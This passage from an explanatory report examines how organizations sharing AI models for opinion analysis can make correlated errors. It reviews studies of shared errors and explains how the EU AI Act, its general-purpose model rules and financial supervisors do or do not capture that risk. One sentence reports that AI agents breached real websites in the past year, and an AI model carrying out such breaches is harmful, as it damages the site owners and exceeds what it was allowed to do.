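The first and last figures follow from the set-up, since 0.75²⁰ is about 0.3%. Variety removes most of the exclusion but leaves far more than independent choices would. We would expect the 20% if the firms made one common decision in about 26% of cases and decided independently in the rest, which is close to the middle row of the earlier table for twenty organizations.

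As in the pymetrics records, some of the rejected applicants were probably just a poor match for the job.

Using a variety of models didn't always give better results. In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take one job. Firms most reliably hired the applicants whom human raters had scored highest when the firms used the newest model from each company, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random mix of models did. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared one model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. A council choosing a single tool may therefore do better with an accurate model that everyone else uses than with an unusual but mediocre one. It has more reason to want a model that makes different mistakes when it is choosing a second tool to check the first.

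### Similar answers to open-ended requests

A model generating themes can write any answer, rather than choosing from a few options as it does in a multiple-choice question. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used software to turn every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with identical answers scoring 1.

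Answers from two different models had an average similarity score between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were asked to describe a range of phone cases and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they should score higher even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found for different models.

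Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, so a real effect remains. But the pairs in that test came from the same model. They are better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different companies' models have converged.

Neither study compares the models with people. Most models' metaphors for time involved a river, but most people's might too, since the comparison goes back to ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but gave up on using them as a baseline because they suspected most participants had used a language model. The researchers conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they leave open whether one exists.

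They also found that rewording a request could make the answers more varied. The most effective wordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. If the same is true of themes, an organization could get some variety by changing its instructions, which is cheaper than changing its vendor.

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

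Many multiple-choice questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others. If two models with nothing in common each choose the tempting answer in 75% of their errors and each of the other two wrong answers in 12.5%, they will choose the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both get wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the average on HELM. The random rate of 33% is much lower because it assumes all wrong answers are equally tempting.

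An assumption like this is called a null model. It describes how models would behave if they were independent, and researchers measure excess agreement against it. Jo and colleagues show how much the result depends on the choice of null model. For example, suppose two tools label each of four comments about the Mill Road bus lane as support or opposition, and neither tool's result affects the other's.

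| Comment | Chance that each tool is right | Chance that the tools agree |
|---|---|---|
| "I support the bus lane." | 90% | 82% |
| "Please don't build this." | 90% | 82% |
| "Wonderful, more traffic cones." | 10% | 82% |
| "Just what my shop needed." | 10% | 82% |

Each tool is right half the time overall. A null model based only on this accuracy predicts that the tools will agree on 50% of comments and both be wrong on 25%. They actually agree on 82% and are both wrong on 41%, so an analyst using this null model would wrongly report a strong monoculture. A null model that accounts for the difficulty of each comment predicts both figures correctly.

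To estimate difficulty, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. In its simplest form,

chance of a right answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. If the two tools have an ability of 0, *d* is 1.28 for the plain comments, which gives 90%, and −1.28 for the sarcastic ones, which gives 10%. If *a* is 1, a stronger tool with an ability of 1 would have a 99% chance on the plain comments and a 39% chance on the sarcastic ones.

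Software estimates these numbers from the models' answers. It then scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and subtracts the predicted chance of a right answer. If two models' remainders tend to rise and fall together, the models agree more than their abilities and the difficulty of the questions can explain.

When Jo and colleagues applied this method to HELM and Hugging Face, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method accounts for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions.

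This changes the explanation for shared errors more than their consequences. A council deciding whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes should look at the unadjusted overlap. The adjusted figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether shared suppliers or training data caused the errors.

### How similar models hide their similarity

Nobody knows in advance how hard each question is, so the software estimates it from how many models get the question wrong. When the models are all alike, this estimate can hide a flaw they share. Suppose an analyst tests ten tools built on one model, and a flaw in that model makes all ten misread "Just what my shop needed" as support. The software will rate the comment as extremely hard, so it will predict that all ten tools fail and won't flag the shared failure as unusual.

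If the analyst adds ten unrelated tools that read the comment correctly, the comment will seem only moderately hard. The software will then estimate that each tool had roughly a 50% chance of misreading it, and the joint failure of the first ten will look improbable.

Jo and colleagues saw this happen with real models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, although the models probably share designs and training data. Correlations appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also trained 40 models of a single type to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Those models' errors seemed unrelated too, until the researchers added other types of model.

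A low adjusted correlation can therefore mean either that the models are independent or that the test included nothing different enough to reveal what they have in common. Jo and colleagues can't tell which is true of HELM. They are more confident that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, where they analysed 451 models. These fell into two groups, which seemed to reflect who developed the models rather than which subjects they were good at.

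### Why a flexible null model can explain anything

Two tools can produce only four results for a comment: both right, only the first right, only the second right, or both wrong. A null model that can assign each comment to one of these four types predicts every result perfectly, leaving no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that such a null model exists for any number of AI models and any pattern of agreement, with at most 2ᵐ types of question for m AI models.

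Such an explanation is empty because it only redescribes the tools' agreement as a property of the comments. But less extreme null models can also explain the agreement away. When Jo and colleagues let models have several kinds of ability instead of one, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero as the number of kinds grew.

Researchers therefore have to decide what agreement to treat as normal, and the data can't decide for them. Jo and colleagues propose three steps:

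1. Choose a diverse set of models and questions, and justify the null models from what is known about how models behave.
2. Repeat the analysis with every null model that seems reasonable.
3. If the results differ, look for the reason, for example by checking whether models group together by developer.

For opinion analysis, it would make sense to include human readers in the test. If people understand "Just what my shop needed" and every model misreads it, the models' shared error can't be explained by the comment being hard for everyone. Jo and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what null model would suit free text, so there is no standard method yet for comparing lists of themes.

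### Whether models' errors reach human judgments

Shared errors matter less if people correct them before acting. In the UK's live tests, reviewers left most of the labels they saw unchanged, but those tests can't show whether the models have affected how people think more generally. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for a wider effect among users of Metaculus, a website for estimating the probability of future events.

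The study first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Each forecast's error was the model's probability of yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At face value, consulting all three models is about as informative as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)).

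The measure itself probably inflates this correlation. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will make the same error on every toss, +0.5 or −0.5, so their errors will be perfectly correlated even though both gave the right probability. Some of the 0.77 must similarly come from events that no one could have predicted. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to the study, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

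The next analysis used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, each 10-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models in the crowd's forecast. The margin of error ran from −0.3 to +0.7 points, so there may have been no effect.

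This test was unlikely to find much, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The "after" forecasts began in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release and before the three models in the study came out. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, since their squared error was about half that of the best one (0.084 compared with 0.161). An official who has to read 4,000 comments in a few days may have more reason to rely on one.

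In the study's last comparison, the crowd's errors before ChatGPT's release already varied across five subjects in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. For instance, both overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared after the release, but the later period had only 60 questions, so the change may be due to chance.

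The study suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If that also happens in opinion analysis, a model may overlook the same points as an experienced official. The official would then be a weaker check on the model than she seems, even if she judged the responses before seeing its answer.

### Training models to fail on different people

Developers might be able to reduce shared errors during training. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a developer that uses one set of training data to build models for several organizations. Each model has to be accurate, and the models should rarely all be wrong about the same person. Whether the developer can achieve this without more data depends on why the models err.

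One cause of shared mistakes is a gap in the training data. Suppose one comment in 1,000 comes from a carer who describes her needs in an unusual way, and the developer trains on 1,000 comments. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them is from such a carer, and every model trained on them may then misread her. Training more models on the same comments won't help. With 3,000 comments the chance falls to 5%, and each further 3,000 cuts it by a factor of about 20. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the amount of data required grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ (gamma) is the chance of joint failure the developer will accept.

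The other cause is chance in the training process, such as a random starting point. Here a developer can make progress by training again on the same data with new random choices. The proof covers methods whose verdict on a person rarely depends on which sample of data they learned from, as long as the random choices stay the same. Write q for the chance that one model misjudges the person, which must be below one half, and s for the chance that two samples lead to different verdicts. For most samples, the chance that all k models misjudge her is then at most

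(2q + √s)ᵏ

If q is 0.1 and s is 0.01, this is 0.3ᵏ, or about 0.2% for five models, and the guarantee holds for at least 90% of samples. However, training methods this stable need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues find that, for a small number of organizations, training each model on separate data is more efficient. The chance that all the models fail is then qᵏ, or 0.001% for five models.

Cohen and colleagues also show that building several products on one foundation model can raise the chance that they all fail together but cannot lower it. Suppose products built on half of all foundation models miss a certain kind of comment 30% of the time, and products built on the other half miss it 10% of the time. Three products on separately chosen models will all miss such a comment 0.8% of the time (0.2³, where 0.2 is the average miss rate). If they share one model, the figure is 1.4%, the average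 of 0.3³ and 0.1³.

These proofs concern yes-or-no decisions with a correct answer, and the researchers leave text generation to future work. Still, they are a reason to ask vendors what data they trained their models on. A vendor that trains its model on separate data may offer more independence than one that writes new instructions for a model its competitors also use.

### From right answers to reasonable readings

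Benchmarks suggest that different companies' models are alike, yet four models often chose different themes for the same US food-assistance comments. Both findings can be true because benchmarks count two models as alike when they choose the same wrong option, while the comparison of themes counted two models as different even when both of their themes were reasonable.

Opinion analysis includes some tasks that have a right answer and some that don't. There is a right answer to whether a comment mentions a carer, and usually to whether it supports the bus lane. Benchmarks are a plausible guide to shared errors on these questions, and the four models' stance errors did seem to overlap. But there is often no right answer to which of a comment's three points matters most. In those cases, a correlation between "errors" means little, because it depends on whose reading the researchers treated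 as correct.

In the test closest to opinion analysis, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight small language models to label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Errors were correlated across most of the models, and more widely than among the image classifiers they also tested. The researchers work for insurers, which could face many claims at once if their clients' models failed together. The results are only suggestive for opinion analysis because the researchers show the correlations as shades on a chart, used only 900 training examples and did not adjust for how difficult each sentence was.

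Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from language models. The scores matched the averages less well for answers that divided the raters. A tool's accuracy on clear cases may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles contested ones. But an average is also a poor standard for a divided group. If half the raters give an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a predicted score of 3 matches the average but none of the individual ratings.

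A better test for opinion tools would have several people read each comment separately and would keep all their readings. If nearly all of them noticed a point, researchers could count leaving it out as an error and check whether different companies' models made the same error. Where the readers disagreed, researchers could compare the range of their readings with the range of the models' readings. For example, almost anyone who read the Mill Road resident's comment would notice her worry about the carer. Two models that filed this worry under different headings, such as "parking" and "care at home", would both have kept her point. But if four companies' models all recorded only her support for the buses, switching from one of those companies to another would not have helped her.

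## What the EU AI Act's risk tiers can and cannot see

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates most AI one product at a time, placing each system in a risk tier according to the danger of its particular use. Most tools for reading opinion belong in the lowest tier, and they stay there however many organizations use them. A separate chapter covers the large models these tools are built on and takes scale into account. Regulators could perhaps extend that chapter to cover a blind spot that thousands of organizations share, but lawmakers wrote it mainly to address other dangers.

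### The four tiers

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. Article 5 bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their vendors must manage the risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. These systems are either part of regulated products, such as medical devices, or have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, policing and migration. Transparency duties apply mainly to chatbots, generated content and emotion recognition, and a high-risk system can have them too.

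A tool belongs in the minimal-risk tier if its use isn't on any of the other lists, and nobody has to show that it is harmless. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) labels the tier "not regulated", which is nearly right, though data protection and discrimination law still apply, as does a duty concerning staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened that duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

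Vendors work out the tier for themselves. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III is whether the tool's intended purpose includes a listed use. The Commission's volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), adds that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

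### Where four tools fall

The Act doesn't cover a British council that consults British residents, so suppose that Mill Road is in Cork, in Ireland.

| Tool | What it analyses | Tier | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter of consultation responses | Text | Minimal risk | None |
| Summarizer of staff survey comments | Text | Minimal risk, unless its purpose includes judging individuals | Annex III, point 4(b) |
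| Tool that infers employees' emotions | Voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Article 5(1)(f) |
| Tool that infers customers' emotions on calls | Voice | High risk | Annex III, point 1(c) |

The Annex III entry that comes closest to covering the consultation sorter is for tools intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, but a consultation is neither. The draft guidelines also exclude tools that research agencies use to analyse and present information objectively. Another entry covers tools that help to decide who receives public benefits, but the sorter makes no decision about the resident herself. No entry applies, even though her comment could affect whether her mother's carer can park outside.

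If the sorter also writes a summary, a transparency duty may apply. Article 50 requires an organization to disclose that AI wrote a text if it publishes the text to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council therefore needn't mention AI if an officer checks the summary and takes editorial responsibility for it, and a council that does disclose its use of AI needn't name the model.

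Point 4(b) is the relevant entry for the survey summarizer. It covers tools that make decisions about terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, or that monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An anonymous summary of what 200 warehouse workers think of their rota evaluates the rota rather than the workers. The nearest official example is probably a tool that monitors an employer's reputation using anonymised online sentiment. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* lists it among the tools the Commission considers exempt or not high-risk.

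The answer changes if the software summarizes comments about one manager and the employer puts the result in her file. The draft guidelines count feedback scores that go into employees' files as evaluations of performance. Under Article 25, an employer that repurposes a minimal-risk tool this way can take on the vendor's duties. Features that suggest what a manager should do are harder to classify. The European Commission treats a decision as the tool's if the person who formally makes it relies heavily on the output. A suggestion to publish the rota earlier could be a decision about working time, which is one of the terms of employment, or an everyday operational decision, which the Commission excludes.

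### Why a voice and a typed comment get different treatment

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal (Global Workplace Law and Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). Outside those settings, emotion recognition is usually legal but classed as high-risk.

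The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. This includes voices, faces and, according to the draft guidelines, the rhythm of someone's typing, but not the words they type. The warehouse worker's employer would be breaking the law if its software inferred from her typing rhythm that she was angry about the rota, but the ban wouldn't apply, at least on the Commission's reading, if the software inferred this from her joke about the app.

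A court may reject that reading. Article 5(1)(f) refers to inferring emotions but doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission adds that condition by reading the ban together with the definition. Its example of permitted text analysis also concerns the tone of an article, which is quite different from an employee's complaint to her employer. Some staff survey platforms already label emotions in written comments, and a court could decide that the ban covers them.

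The Commission gives a much closer example for customer calls, a call centre tool that judges how satisfied customers are from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices. The Commission considers this tool high-risk even if the results are only for statistics. The ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't apply to the customers, but it does apply to the call centre agent, so the tool must not infer the agent's emotions.

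If the Commission's example about typed text extends to transcripts, a vendor could avoid the high-risk tier by transcribing the call and analysing only the words. A listener might hear from the Scottish customer's voice that she had given up on her shoes, but the transcript would lose that clue. Treating voice and text differently therefore protects people from having their bodies monitored but does little to keep them from being misunderstood.

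### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a vendor exempt a tool from the high-risk tier even if its use is in Annex III. The tool has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews them.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

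The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability. Summarizing comments about a named manager would probably count as profiling.

The Cork council's vendor doesn't need this exemption, because consultation sorting isn't in Annex III, but the Commission's examples help in judging what the sorter does. In one, software files visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary". The Commission would exempt it if it doesn't hide documents, evaluate them by ranking them or label some as more useful than others. Theme mapping with a list drawn up by officials resembles this filing. Theme generation and summaries with room for only five themes are closer to hiding, since they can determine which points officials see.

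The Commission's reasoning implies that a tool that draws up the themes does more than clerical work. If Annex III covered consultation sorting, the tool's vendor would struggle to claim the exemption for procedural tasks.

### Why a thousand users count the same as one

A vendor must classify its tool before putting it on the market, when it has no users. The sorter is minimal-risk whether its only customer is the Cork council or 2,000 councils and ministries subscribe. Likewise, a voice tool that infers employees' emotions is illegal even if only one small firm uses it.

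The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk assessment for any one of the twenty organizations in the earlier example would be the same whether or not they shared a model, and it wouldn't include the chance that all of them missed the same concern. That would be an aggregate harm, which appears only when many individually acceptable uses are considered together.

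The draft guidelines require a vendor to classify several AI components as a single system in one situation, when they jointly influence a decision about an individual. This stops vendors from escaping the high-risk tier by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. But the rule applies only within one product, so it doesn't cover a component shared by many organizations' products.

### Adding a use to the high-risk list

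Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without new legislation. When it assesses the risk, it must consider how widely organizations use that type of system or are likely to use it. It must also consider whether the harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on a particular group, which would suit a complaint about harm to carers.

The Commission can add even a widespread use to the Act's high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Staff surveys could come under employment, and consultations perhaps under "democratic processes", part of the area that includes elections. A shoe retailer's software for reading customer reviews doesn't obviously fit any of them. The Commission would also have to argue that omitting a sentence about parking is as harmful as wrongly refusing someone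 unemployment benefit. It might make that case for thousands of omissions together, but the Act doesn't explain how to compare many small harms with one large one.

Every year, the Commission must consider whether to amend the list. In its first review, many member states saw no need for changes, mostly because the high-risk rules weren't yet in force. The Commission also consulted the public and analysed databases of AI incidents. Such databases are a poor source of evidence for this kind of aggregate harm, because a comment that twenty organizations misfile doesn't produce an incident at any of them. The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas themselves until August 2028.

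### When a model poses a systemic risk

The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI covers the foundation models underneath the tools. It uses the idea of systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
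- It can spread at scale through the products that use the model.

A model that led thousands of organizations to overlook the same concerns could well meet the conditions on impact and spread. The condition on capabilities is harder to meet, since small and old models also tend to favour common, clearly worded views. A regulator could point to the multiple-choice tests in which more accurate models more often chose the same wrong answer. If the same is true of opinion analysis, more capable models would more often miss the same concerns. But nobody has shown this, and a risk that grows with capability isn't necessarily specific to the most capable models.

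Under Article 51, a model gets the chapter's stricter duties if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or word fragment, of text. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model Qualtrics uses to label customer calls, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

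6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold, so the presumption wouldn't cover Llama 3.1 8B even if every call centre in Europe used it.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is the closest the Act comes to counting the organizations that depend on one model, although meeting this criterion doesn't automatically put the model in the stricter category.

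The count may also leave out most of the organizations that use the model to read opinion. If 40 vendors build feedback platforms on one model and each has 500 employers as customers, the model reads comments for 20,000 employers, but only the 40 vendors have accounts with its developer. The Act doesn't define "registered business users", so it's unclear whether the employers count. Even if they do, the total also includes companies that use the model to write software, so it can't show how many use it to read opinion.

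### What developers have to look for

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption to infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A consultation summary that leaves out carers would be very unlikely to count as one.

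Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. As published in July 2025, the Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include homogenization or shared dependence on one model. Signatories must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and society, and the Code treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's reach. A conscientious developer could therefore investigate whether its model makes organizations overlook the same things, but the Code does not specifically mention this question.

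A developer would also be badly placed to answer it alone. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out who should be responsible for risk at each developer, dividing the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, all within the same company. If models from four companies all recorded only the Mill Road resident's support for the buses, each developer could assess its own model thoroughly without learning that the others shared the problem.

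*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026). That is a reasonable priority after a year in which AI agents breached real websites, but it suggests that regulators are unlikely to examine survey summaries soon.

### What the EU database records

The Act also creates an EU database of AI systems. Vendors must register their high-risk systems and, as the draft guidelines explain, any system they have exempted under Article 6(3). Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems.

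Of the four tools, only the customer-call tool would have an entry in the database. The consultation sorter and the ordinary survey summarizer wouldn't appear even as exempted systems, because a vendor can exempt only a tool that is in Annex III. An official in Cork therefore couldn't use the database to find out which other councils rent the same sorter.

For a high-risk system, the registration entry gives the vendor, the product's name and purpose, a short description of how it works, and the countries where it is available. It doesn't have to name the foundation model or give the number of customers. If twenty vendors registered tools for customer calls, a reader would see twenty products and might assume they were independent. Vendors should describe any model they took from another company in their technical documentation, but they give that documentation to authorities on request and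 don't publish it.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that vendors need weren't ready. The dates below come from European Parliament Research.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
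| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans; marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The new bans raise the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They cover child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who haven't consented, so they don't affect opinion analysis. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also gives a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's team for enforcing the Act.

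For now, the tool that analyses employees' voices for emotion is illegal, and a company that analyses customers' voices for emotion must tell them. The vendor of the customer tool has another year to meet the high-risk requirements. The text tools are subject only to the duty on staff AI literacy and any transparency duties for the summaries they write. Developers of general-purpose models already have duties, but those whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2027 deadline applies to GPT-4o, which wrote several of the summaries discussed earlier.

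### Whether risk tiers are the wrong approach

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argued in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) that European AI policy concentrated on harm to individuals and neglected harm to society, such as damage to democracy or equality. People may not know that AI has affected them, or the effect on each person may be too small to justify a complaint, even if the total effect is large. Smuha proposed borrowing from environmental law, which lets the public see impact assessments and challenge decisions without each person having to prove an injury. The analogy is good because twenty factories can together poison a river even if each keeps within its own limits.

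Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado makes a related criticism in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that risk regulation deals badly with harms that are hard to measure and often gives the people affected little say. Both problems apply to the consultation sorter. A council can measure the tool's F1 score, but the loss when officials stop noticing a kind of concern is much harder to measure, and residents have no part in classifying the tool.

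Smuha and Kaminski wrote before the Act took its final form. Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal, so a defender of the Act can say that lawmakers have since dealt with part of the problem. Defenders also argue that a short list of high-risk uses keeps the burden proportionate, which is the Commission's stated reason for making the list in Annex III exhaustive. Raposo (2026), however, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as excessive and describes the Omnibus changes as "more cosmetic than real".

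The argument about proportionality is persuasive for the text tools. If high-risk duties made sorting software expensive, some councils would go back to leaving most comments unread. The duties could also increase dependence on a few suppliers. Suppose compliance costs each vendor €100,000. A vendor with 1,000 customers could recover that by charging each of them €100, but a vendor with 10 customers would have to charge each €10,000. Small vendors might stop selling the tools, and their customers would probably move to large ones. Applying the duties only to vendors with more than a certain number of customers would avoid this, but the tiers have no such threshold.

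The tiers work as intended for the two voice tools, where the main harm is to the person being observed. An employee shouldn't have her anger measured, whether or not other employers do it. Even here, the high-risk duties would do little to reveal errors shared by different vendors' tools. The vendor of the customer-call tool will have to test its accuracy and monitor its performance after sale, with data from the companies that use it. The vendor might then learn that the tool misjudges Scottish callers at all of those companies. This is an advantage over the minimal tier, where no vendor has to look for such errors. But if a rival's tool runs on the same model and makes the same mistake, neither vendor has to compare its results with the other's.

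The claim that duties on developers fill the gap is weaker, at least for now. Developers can repair a model for every organization that uses it, so it makes sense to give them some of the responsibility. But to find out what organizations had missed, they would need the original comments, the vendors' instructions and the final reports, and they don't normally have all three. The Commission could ask a developer to study the question with a few vendors under Article 55's duty to assess risks to society. The developer could object that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, and the Court of Justice hasn't yet ruled on that objection.

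## Financial supervision and public registers as ways to see shared dependence

The EU's risk tiers classify products one at a time, but some authorities already look across many organizations. Financial regulators track the suppliers that banks and insurers share, and some governments publish registers of the AI tools their departments use. Neither was designed with opinion analysis in mind. Regulators can demand information that a council or a customer could not get, though they mostly use this power to prevent breakdowns. Anyone can read the registers, which can include the model behind a tool, but they cover only public bodies and depend on officials to fill them in well.

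### Why bank regulators watch the whole system

Bank supervisors check whether each firm could survive a bad year. They also study the financial system as a whole, because careful firms can still fail together.

Suppose ten investment funds each hold £100 million of the same bond. To limit its losses, each fund sells £20 million whenever the price falls by 5%. One fund's sale lowers the price by only 0.5%, so the rule looks prudent to an inspector who examines that fund. But if bad news lowers the price by 5%, all ten funds sell at once, which lowers it by another 5% and triggers the rule again.

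The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that such risks can arise when firms lack the information or the incentive to consider the combined effect of their actions. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, says it thinks AI could create this kind of risk in lending. If many banks use models with the same hidden error, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply to the same kinds of borrower. The Committee compares this with the 2008 crisis, which came after many institutions had mispriced risk together.

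As with the funds, inspecting any one of twenty councils that sort comments with the same model doesn't reveal the problem. But each fund's sale makes things worse for the other nine, whereas one council's failure to notice carers doesn't make the next council more likely to miss them. The harm can still add up, but without that feedback there is less reason to expect a sudden crisis, or an investigation prompted by one.

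### Outages and shared misjudgements

Firms that share an AI supplier can all lose a service at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages around the world, including in banking and payments. If firms share a model, they can also make the same bad decision while everything appears to work. The Bank of England discusses these dangers separately, and they need different remedies.

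| | Outage at a shared supplier | Shared misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
| How people find out | The service stops | Through losses or complaints, perhaps years later |
| Does running the same model on another cloud help? | Often | No |
| Does a different model help? | Yes, if it's available | Only if it makes different mistakes |
| What happens to the Mill Road consultation | The chart arrives late | The chart arrives on time, without the carer |

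Regulators have made much more progress on outages, which matter least for opinion analysis. A bank that can't process payments for a day is in serious trouble, but a council can usually wait a day for a chart of public opinion.

### What financial authorities measure

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally. In 2024 it named dependence on outside suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. It warned that models with similar designs and training data could produce correlated outputs and make a market crisis worse.

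The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examines how authorities could detect shared dependence. It draws on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Many respondents asked firms about AI from outside suppliers, but few collected information on correlated behaviour.

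The FSB suggests monitoring supplier dependence by counting how many critical AI services rely on one provider or on closely connected ones. It also wants authorities to estimate how long firms would need to switch providers, and how much of the ordinary software they buy contains AI. To monitor correlated behaviour, it suggests counting the firms that use each popular pre-trained model and recording the models' features and training data.

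That last indicator is the closest any financial authority has come to the kind of measure needed here. But the FSB presents it as a stand-in, because direct measures, such as stress tests or measures of how firms' models interact, don't yet exist. A supervisor could use the count to find *n* from the earlier arithmetic, the number of organizations that share a model, but not ρ, the extent to which their errors coincide.

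The FSB also cites Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that trading volumes and the volatility of returns were associated with ChatGPT outages. Studying outages can reveal dependence without asking anyone to disclose it, but it wouldn't work well for opinion tools, since most of their work can wait until the model is back. A vendor's switch to a new model might reveal dependence on these tools' models instead. If the themes that hundreds of employers report all shift in the month of the switch, the model was probably shaping those themes.

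### What the data leave out

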